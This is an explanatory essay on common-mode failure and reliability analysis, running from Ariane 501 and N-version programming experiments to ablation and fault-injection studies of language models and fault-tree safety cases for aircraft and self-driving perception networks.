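The best-documented failure of an identical software backup is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup, ready to take over if the main flight computer detected a failure.

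Each unit ran an alignment routine that calculated horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. The program converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly than its successor, Ariane 5. About 37 seconds after the start of Ariane 5's launch sequence, the number became too large to convert, and the processor raised an error.

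The backup unit reached this point first and shut down, and the active unit did the same within one 72-millisecond data cycle. The flight computer tried to switch to the backup but couldn't, because the backup was already off. By then the active unit was sending a diagnostic pattern. The flight computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The order in which the units failed made no practical difference, because if the backup had failed second, it would have taken over for only a fraction of a second before failing on the same number.

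The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's load below 80% and believed that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief was wrong for horizontal bias on Ariane 5, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The routine had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this allowed a quick restart on Ariane 4 after a late hold in the countdown. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989.

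The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any error. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, because the other unit is then almost certainly healthy. On Ariane 501, the rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and suggested that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates.

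In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this fault. Both units ran the same code and, because they were on the same rocket, received the same input that triggered the fault. Any additional copies would have failed too. Ariane 4's successful flights were not evidence against this, because they had never produced such an input.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program share its faults, so an obvious remedy is to take a majority vote among separately written programs. This approach, which Eckhardt and Lee modelled, is called N-version programming.

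In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared each version's 241 outputs for every input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

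The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst succeeded on 99.03%. The average version failed on about 7 tests in 10,000. But the failures overlapped:

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number would have been about 126. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, compared with an expected number of less than one under independence.

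To test independence formally, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability P that more than one version fails on a given test, assuming independence. Over n tests the number of coincident failures K should then be close to nP, and

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how far it strays, in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and they obtained 100.51.

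The table implies that two versions failed together on about 13 tests in a million, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. So when one version failed, any given other version failed on the same test about 2% of the time, compared with 0.05% if failures were independent. An identical copy would have failed every time. Using a separately written version instead of a copy therefore removed most of the common failures, but left far more than independence would predict.

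The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from different universities shared failures, as did programs from the same university, which makes shared teaching an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others, an idea that Eckhardt and Lee had expressed mathematically.

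Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another way that separately written versions can fail together, which he and a colleague found in programs for a nuclear reactor trip. When a program combines several conditions with a logical OR, any true condition makes the output true. A wrong value for one condition therefore affects the output only when all the others are false, which happens with some probability P₀. If two versions make internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀, and they visibly fail together with probability abP₀. This is 1/P₀ times the product of their visible failure rates. If P₀ is 1 in 50, coincident failures are fifty times as frequent as multiplying those rates predicts, even though the internal errors are independent. The missile program contains many such ORs, so Bishop thinks it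 may be something of a worst case.

### The critics and the later experiments

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that classroom programmers working without a prescribed method had not really done N-version programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said that their own experiment with six programming languages had produced almost no identical faults.

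Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The six-language experiment had counted faults in the code but had never tested whether failures coincided, and two different faults can cause failures on the same input. Its specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which reduces diversity. A NASA experiment with twenty versions, written by a method close to the critics' own, had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

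The reply is convincing on independence itself, and no later result has overturned it. The critics had a better case about what counts as failure. One of them, Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. The railway signals in Gothenburg turned red whenever two separately written programs disagreed, so two different errors at once did no harm there, but a rocket in flight cannot stop safely.

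The critics were also right that a better process would help, though it didn't bring independence. The improvement from voting among three versions varies a good deal:

| Programs | How much less often a voted triple fails than one version |
|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's missile program | about 18 times |
| NASA's inertial measurement program | 4 times |
| A flight controller by the University of Iowa and Rockwell | 13 times, or 58 if voting also corrects errors |

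If the programs in the missile experiment had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In a 1997 analysis of the same data, cited by Daniels and Tudor, Hatton put the gain at five- to ninefold over a typical single program of the day. Bishop attributes the flight controller's better result largely to its programs having fewer faults in common.

He also shows why voting works best when each version is already likely to be fault-free. If each version has probability q of containing no fault, at least two of three are fault-free with probability q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.5 this is 0.5, no better than a single program. At q = 0.9 it is 0.97, so the risk of not having a fault-free majority is about 3%, compared with a 10% risk that a single program contains a fault. Voting can do better than this when faulty versions fail on different inputs.

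Airlines fly with diverse software today, but regulators disagree about how much it is worth. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European agency EASA will not accept a careful development process as the only protection against a common-mode loss of all flight controls, while its American counterpart disagrees. Cost was always the main practical objection, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The value of these versions depends mainly on whether different models make different mistakes.

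### Why testing cannot settle it

For modest reliability targets, engineers can test the finished system instead of arguing about dependence. Aircraft makers, however, have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

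Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take for a system with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. The expected wait for even one failure is as follows:

| Copies on test | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that more than ten copies would rarely be affordable. More copies can now be run, and a million copies of a program in data centres would finish the test in little more than a year. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible. The results then depend on whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. For example, Ariane 5's inertial units would have passed any number of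 tests that used Ariane 4 trajectories.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less of the remaining risk than the previous repair did. In one set of programs that Butler and Finelli examined, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

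Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit from a different direction. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. At t = t₀ this is one half. A billion hours without a failure therefore justify even odds of another billion, and a thousand hours justify even odds of another thousand. Anyone who claims more has to bring the confidence from somewhere else, such as the developer's record. That doesn't carry much weight either. If a method has produced ten satisfactory systems out of ten, the same reasoning gives the eleventh a chance of 11 in 12, which is far from the certainty that a one-in-a-billion claim needs.

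Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would avoid these difficulties if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one execution in a million, running once a second under a majority vote. If failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in any hour can only be bounded between zero and about 1 in 100. Narrowing that range requires measuring how often pairs of versions fail together, but these joint failures must be as rare as the system failures, which would take too long to observe.

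A long test without coincident failures can even be misleading. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failure. An analyst who then concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence among moderately reliable programs, but no feasible experiment is long enough to confirm it among extremely reliable ones.

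### Digital protection systems in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants face this difficulty in their protection systems, which shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. The system at Sizewell B in England needed a probability of failure on demand of no more than 1 in 10 million. The requirement for a later reactor design, the UK EPR, was 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in ways to check it. By the rule of three, supporting the newer figure would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

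One way to reduce shared failures is to make the channels differ in more than their code. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so no voting between them is needed. Bishop favours this kind of diversity because separately written programs can all correctly implement the same wrong specification.

When channels run the same software, analysts need a beta for it but have hardly any records from which to estimate one. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted Humphreys's hardware checklist to software, where a common-cause failure needs both a shared defect and a shared trigger. They raised the maximum beta from 0.3 to 0.999, since identical programs can share nearly all their failures, and gave more weight to software diversity. They also replaced the category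 for physical separation with one for the similarity of the channels' inputs. A wall between two computers can keep a fire from reaching both, but it can't stop a bad reading from a shared sensor from triggering the same defect in each. The scores still rest on expert judgement, so the betas are structured estimates rather than measurements.

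## Experiments inside networks: whether the parts have failure rates of their own

So far the calculations have treated a whole program as one component. An analyst can often learn more by dividing a component into parts, as the nuclear manual does when it splits a pressure tank's controls into relays and a timer. For a neural network, that would mean assigning failure rates to its internal parts. A part's failure can serve as a basic event only if the part has a clear boundary, a failed state that someone can recognise without looking at the system's output, a failure rate that holds across contexts, and effects that combine through AND and OR gates.

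The smallest candidate is a single weight. Most language models are transformers, which also have larger parts:

- A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function.
- An attention head moves information from earlier pieces of a text to the piece that the model is processing.
- A layer combines a set of attention heads with a block of neurons. Models have dozens of layers, which run one after another.
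- An expert is one of many alternative blocks of neurons in a layer of a mixture-of-experts model. A router picks a few experts for each piece of text.

Each of these parts has an exact boundary in the model's file, so an engineer can point to expert 68 in layer 1 and list its weights. Functions may not divide along the same boundaries, because networks usually spread one function over many parts and use one part for many functions.

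To find out what a part does, researchers usually remove it from a trained model and measure how much worse the model performs. They call this ablation. In practice, they replace the part's output with zero, an average, or the output it gave for a different text.

### Removing weights, neurons and experts

Deleting a single weight can ruin a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found weights whose removal reduces accuracy to the level of guessing and raises perplexity about a thousandfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and a value of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely options. Llama-7B has one such "super weight" among roughly 7 billion. According to *The Super Weight*, Apple's own account of the research, deleting thousands of other unusual weights, including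 larger ones, did little harm. The super weight produces an extremely large value that persists through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Without that value, the model's output shifts towards common filler words.

Later work has confirmed the effect but has not shown that it is general. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Across 1,000 text samples, the same nine weight positions in that model produced the largest spikes every time. But when they deleted the two largest weights in five other models, they found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this evidence is weak because they picked the weights by size. The earlier work had shown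 that size is a poor guide, so their search may have missed super weights.

*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, looked for the spikes themselves in mixture-of-experts models. Deleting the suspected weights stopped Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text, but three other models kept working normally. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch restored about 93% of the lost performance through a different, more distributed route, without relearning the deleted weight.

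Whole experts show the same unevenness. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed the few experts that produce extreme internal values and compared the damage with that from removing experts at random:

| Model | Experts removed | Maths test | Intact | Key experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | School word problems | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
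| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | School word problems | 37.8% | 9.8% | 37.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | School word problems | 57.3% | 24.3% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 2024 AIME competition | 79.3% | 0% | 77.7% |

The three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are the ones in which Wesel found super weights.

Models differ widely in how many neurons they can lose before their output collapses. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes masking neurons step by step in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that process images as well as text. As the number of masked neurons grew, the output first got poorer and then collapsed into repeated words. The collapse occurred at step 5 in LLaVA but only at step 1,200 in InstructBLIP.

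### Importance changes with the task

Whether a network needs a particular layer can depend entirely on the task. A cooling system, by contrast, needs its pump in both hot and cold water, even though the pump may fail more often in hot water.

How much removing layers harms a language model can depend on the task. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers that changed its input least, then briefly retrained the model to repair the join. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, Llama-2 models lost little accuracy until 45–55% of their layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The threshold was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen models. But on school maths problems and a test of common sense, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as any layers were removed.

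Later studies have shown that the deeper layers matter more than the exam results suggested. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and scored it on MMLU in different ways. Only the first few layers were critical when the score depended only on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, but removing middle or deep layers also caused large losses when the model had to write out its answer.

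Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models. The models mostly kept their ability to summarise, but removing certain layers, which differed from model to model, sharply lowered their maths and programming scores. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote code with many more unbalanced parentheses. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled after giving a valid answer, though its score didn't fall. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the worst losses from removing a single layer were 60–80% in maths but only 10–30% in factual recall.

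Retraining doesn't fully repair the damage. After cutting layers from a Llama model, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all its remaining weights on maths problems. Its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the intact model's 79.3%.

Attention heads can be just as specialised. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing certain heads cut accuracy on school maths by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others did little or no harm.

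Whether a damaged model has failed can depend on the test. DeepSeek-R1 without its ten key experts solved none of the competition problems, yet its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. By contrast, the perplexity of OLMo-7B without two super weights rose more than 4,000-fold, but the model still answered 60% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, compared with 73% before. To enter "layer 23 has failed" in a fault tree, an analyst would have to specify the task and the scoring method, and would need a separate tree for each combination.

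### Self-repair and the limits of gates

A tree of AND and OR gates combines yes-or-no events, and another failure can never make the system work again. Networks violate both conditions, partly because of how transformers connect their layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the total that reaches layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what that layer adds. The final result is the sum of the original input and every layer's contribution. If the contributions were independent, deleting one of 80 would usually matter little. But every layer reads the total so far, so deleting one changes the input of all the layers after it.

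Later layers can partly make up for the loss of an earlier layer's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how strongly each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the score more than it had before, and some later blocks of neurons that had been lowering the score lowered it less. The final drop in score would therefore understate what the altered layer had contributed.

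This looks like a standby pump starting up, which an AND gate could represent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the backups by removing the primary heads and then measuring how much more important each remaining head has become. This growth in importance correlated positively with the actual repair in 11 of 12 held-out tests.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the standby picture is wrong. They asked four models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each, the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the difference between the true and false verdicts. Instead of deleting the core, they turned its signal down in steps. On their scale λ = 1 is the intact signal, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 gives the core the value it would have for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should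 contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, and then contribute more. They found straight lines instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a later part's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the share that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. The researchers tested 81 later parts, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the part's contribution rose as the core's signal fell. Such counterweights also act in the intact model, often against the correct answer, and removing the core only weakens this effect. The researchers chose parts linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights in a whole network could be very different. But the straight lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses that weren't used in the fit, which is good evidence against a switch within the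 tested range.

Removing a part that works against the correct answer can improve the output, and a gate tree cannot represent a component whose failure helps.

Layers also counteract one another in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 pieces of text. In five of seven model families, these contributions tended to partly oppose each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In models that do, each layer's output is partly revised by the next, so an error in that output isn't necessarily a failure.

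Experts also act in combination. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, scored each expert by the size of its output and each pair by the size of their outputs when the router selects both. In GLM-4.5-Air, the pair scores averaged 33% of the individual ones. These scores measure joint use, not observed damage, but the team also used them to choose which 40–50% of experts to delete. In every test on software-engineering tasks, the reduced models beat those from a leading method that scores experts separately, by up to 6.1%.

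An analyst could add pairs of experts to a fault tree as joint events. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models tested, has 48 layers with 256 experts each, which makes about 1.6 million pairs within layers, not counting triples or pairs across layers.

### Hardware that does fail

The chips and memory that run a network do have failure rates. Some faults stop the program, but others cause silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect a training run the size of Gemini's every one to two weeks. That is about 3 to 6 events per 1,000 hours for the whole cluster, a rate that can be used directly in a fault tree.

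The consequences are harder to predict. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service for this fault. The effects varied from machine to machine. Most errors were small, but some caused sudden jumps in the training error or led to different final weights. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step could limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

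The effect of corruption on a fleet depends on whether it occurs during training or after deployment. After deployment, a memory fault in one server affects the copy on that server, so faults in separate machines can be as independent as those in separate pumps, apart from shared causes such as a bad batch of chips. If a fault changes the weights during training, the developer loads the changed weights onto every machine, so a random failure of one chip can become a systematic fault in the whole fleet.

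Engineers study faults that occur after training by introducing them deliberately. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per trial in three language models on 13 tasks. Some flips changed a stored weight, and others changed an intermediate result. They switched off random sampling so that any difference in the output came from the fault. Average accuracy fell by up to about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on maths and programming.

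The effect of a fault depended heavily on when and where it occurred. On yes-or-no reading questions, the models averaged 83.7% without faults. A wrong intermediate result while the model was producing the first piece of its answer lowered this to 79.5%, but one during later pieces had no effect, because the first piece already contained the answer. Later calculations often diluted errors from the early and middle layers, while the last three or four layers were more vulnerable. In the final layer, the most sensitive operation was the one that compresses the neurons' many outputs into a smaller set of numbers. Faults there lowered scores by 7 to 10 points. In programming tasks, faults in stored weights did more harm than faults in single results, because a damaged weight continues to affect the rest of the answer.

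Damage also depends on which bit flips. The models stored each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the scale), and ten for the remaining digits. Flipping the last of the ten digit bits changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768. Huang and colleagues found that a few exponent bits account for most of the severe damage.

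Random flips are therefore usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about three of every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. In 26 of 500 trials (5.2%), the model failed catastrophically, with perplexity above 100. In most of the other 474, perplexity stayed close to normal. The researchers then replayed individual flips from some of the failed trials and found that a single flip could be enough to cause a collapse.

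A flipped bit meets most of the requirements for a basic event. It has an exact location, engineers can find it by comparing the weights with the original file, without running the model, and they can measure how often memory faults occur. A flipped bit in the super weight could therefore be a basic event in a fault tree. If faults hit all weights equally often, about one in 7 billion would hit the super weight of Llama-7B, and only some of those would change it enough to matter.

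### Wrong answers without broken parts

Hardware faults explain very few of a network's mistakes because, in normal use, they affect only a tiny share of runs. Even when every run had a fault in its most sensitive stage, the three models were wrong on about 21% of the reading questions, compared with 16% without faults.

When an undamaged network gives a wrong date, every weight has the value that training gave it and every multiplication is correct, so an analyst who inspected the parts one by one would find none broken. Ariane 5's inertial units failed in the same way, with all their hardware working.

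Defining failure instead as a wrong output for the given input would require a standard for each part's output. A cooling pump has a minimum flow, but training scores only the network's final output and sets no acceptance criterion for head 12 in layer 35. Without such a criterion, the only sign of failure is a wrong answer from the network, so the analyst has to treat the whole network as the component.

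Removal experiments don't fill this gap. The probability that a part fails and causes a wrong answer is

P(part fails) × P(wrong answer, given that the part has failed)

and a removal experiment estimates only the second factor. Switching off the power supply of the cooling system shows that both pumps depend on it, but says nothing about how often blackouts occur. For a super weight, the second factor is close to 1 on most tasks. The first is zero in normal operation, unless the hardware damages the weight.

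Even the second factor depends on the method of removal. McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between replacement outputs taken from different prompts. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, zeroing a part and replacing its output with an average are different doses, and the size of each depends on the data. Removal experiments are still good evidence that a capability depends on a part, and they can identify the weights that most need protection against memory faults or compression.

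### Networks built from clearer parts

Boundaries between parts may be hard to draw because of how developers train ordinary networks, and different training could remove the difficulty. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed everything the model didn't need, leaving a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Each circuit could perform its task alone, and removing it while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance.

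*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. One weight can still take part in several circuits, but these explanations are much closer to a list of components than anything available for a standard network.

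It could also supply the missing acceptance criterion. If researchers know that a circuit counts open brackets, they can compare its count with the true number and identify a wrong count as a failure of that circuit, without checking the model's final output.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices show exactly when each expert runs, so an engineer can count the demands on each one. Estimating a probability of failure on demand also requires counting failures, which again needs a criterion for each expert. Such criteria might be easier to write for more specialised experts. But Wesel suspects that specialisation is also why Qwen3-MoE has super weights, since a network that stores knowledge in only one place has no substitute for that place.

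None of this work has produced a failure rate usable in a fault tree. The studies of sparse circuits show which parts a task needs, and the layer experiments show what kinds of error removing a layer causes. Ahmad and colleagues come close to judging particular neurons, but they included only statements that the intact model had classified correctly, so they left out the natural failures needed to calculate a rate.

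Measuring a failure rate seems feasible for a simple circuit. Researchers would have to define correct behaviour, run the model on inputs that match its operational profile, and count the errors. A few thousand runs would support a figure like the cooling pump's.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such circuits, however, could greatly underestimate how often they fail together, because parts of one network work on the same input. A long, deeply nested program could cause errors in both the circuit that counts brackets and one that keeps track of variables. The same problem arises with two image classifiers that tend to misclassify the same images.

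## Safety analyses that treat a whole network as one component

An engineer who can't assign failure rates to the parts of a network can still put the whole network into a fault tree as a single basic event. For that event, the engineer needs only the probability that the network gives a wrong output when used. A developer can estimate this probability without inspecting the weights, by running the network on labelled inputs and counting the errors.

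Aircraft and car engineers have both treated a whole network as one component in safety analyses, mostly for networks that recognise objects from sensor data. A single network makes far too many errors to meet the usual safety targets. The analyses therefore combine results from several images or sensors and multiply their error probabilities, which assumes that the errors are independent.

### An emergency braking system for aircraft

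Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a neural network's allowable error rate from a safety target for an aircraft. His example, adapted from an earlier study, is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted part of an airport. A camera films the ground ahead, and a network classifies each image by whether it contains a No Entry sign. A simple program confirms the sign if enough of twelve consecutive results are positive. A confirmed sign triggers an alert in the cockpit.

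The top event of the fault tree is a malfunction of this alert. It can occur if hardware fails, the warning system or braking controller malfunctions, or the sign detector passes a wrong result to the controller. Pai leaves out errors in the conventional software, as aviation practice recommends, but gives the sign detector a failure probability and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

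He justifies this much as Butler and Finelli did for ordinary programs, by locating the randomness in the inputs. For a network that has stopped learning and uses no random draws, the failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, 1(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. In the terms of Eckhardt and Lee, this is the average of a difficulty function that takes only the values 0 and 1.

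Because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, a malfunction of the alert counts as minor, and regulators allow one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the possible causes, adjusts for the number of signs on a typical flight, and limits the detector to 2 missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

The next step is to turn this into a limit for single images. Suppose the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, and the program needs at least six detections out of twelve. The program then overlooks the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. The k-out-of-n formula for redundant pumps, applied to images, shows that the probability of this reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 in 100,000, so a network that misses one sign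 image in ten would be good enough. He calculates that a tester needs 26,393 independent images to check the network's error rate to within 0.012 with 99.9% confidence.

### Twelve images of one sign

However, the twelve images are not independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the system has to work from 85 metres away, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes need about 20 metres. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for all twelve images, which show the same sign in the same light through the same lens.

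Pai acknowledges this. He defends assuming independence when writing requirements, but says that testers must not rely on that assumption when they check whether a finished detector meets the requirements, and must use real image sequences instead.

A network can meet the requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs. Suppose it misses 5% of images in dry weather and 30% in rain, and that it rains during one taxi operation in ten. Its average miss rate is 7.5%, below the limit of 10%. But in rain, it misses seven or more of the twelve images on 3.9% of operations. Overall, the detector overlooks the sign on about 39 operations in 10,000, almost twenty times the target. This calculation still assumes that the images are independent once the weather is fixed.

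Only a test of the whole detector can rule this out. By the rule of three, the test would need about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign, which is feasible for a warning whose failure is minor. A test like this wouldn't be feasible for a function whose loss could destroy the aircraft, where the limit is about one failure in a billion hours. Pai also leaves out false alarms for now, which he says makes his requirements too optimistic.

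### Mobileye's separate channels

Self-driving cars face targets close to the aviation limit. Three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, estimate in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one fatal accident per billion hours. Showing this by direct testing would take more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and they say any change to the car's planning software would restart the count.

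One proposed design gives a car three subsystems that rely on different sensing technologies. Each judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can err by overlooking a danger (a miss) or by reporting one that isn't there (a ghost).

The argument doesn't need full independence. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call two errors "one side c-approximate independent" if

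P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second)

for some constant c. Independent errors satisfy this with c = 1. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error, and three subsystems form three pairs. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for each kind of error, then

P(wrong vote) ≤ 3cp² + 3cp² = 6cp²

With c = 1, a limit of one in a billion allows each subsystem to fail about 1.3 times in 100,000, so testing each one takes on the order of 10⁵ hours of driving data instead of 10⁹.

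The analysis depends on c staying small. If ρ is the error correlation, c is about 1 + ρ/p. With p at 1.3 in 100,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes c nearly 800. Keeping c below 10 requires a correlation below about 0.0001.

The three authors support a small c with physical reasoning. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which rarely trouble a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but in different ways. The camera may miss an object while the lidar detects one that isn't there. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared errors than between two cameras, but they don't show that the correlation is below one in ten thousand.

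Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable*, presents a simpler version with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each can drive the car alone. The goal is one safety-relevant sensing failure per 10⁷ hours. If each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours and the two are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10⁸ hours. Weast estimates that 100 test cars could demonstrate a single channel's failure rate in a few months.

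This version no longer includes the constant c, although the goal leaves room for some dependence between the channels. A correlation of up to about 0.0009 would still meet the goal. At 0.01, the two channels would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows.

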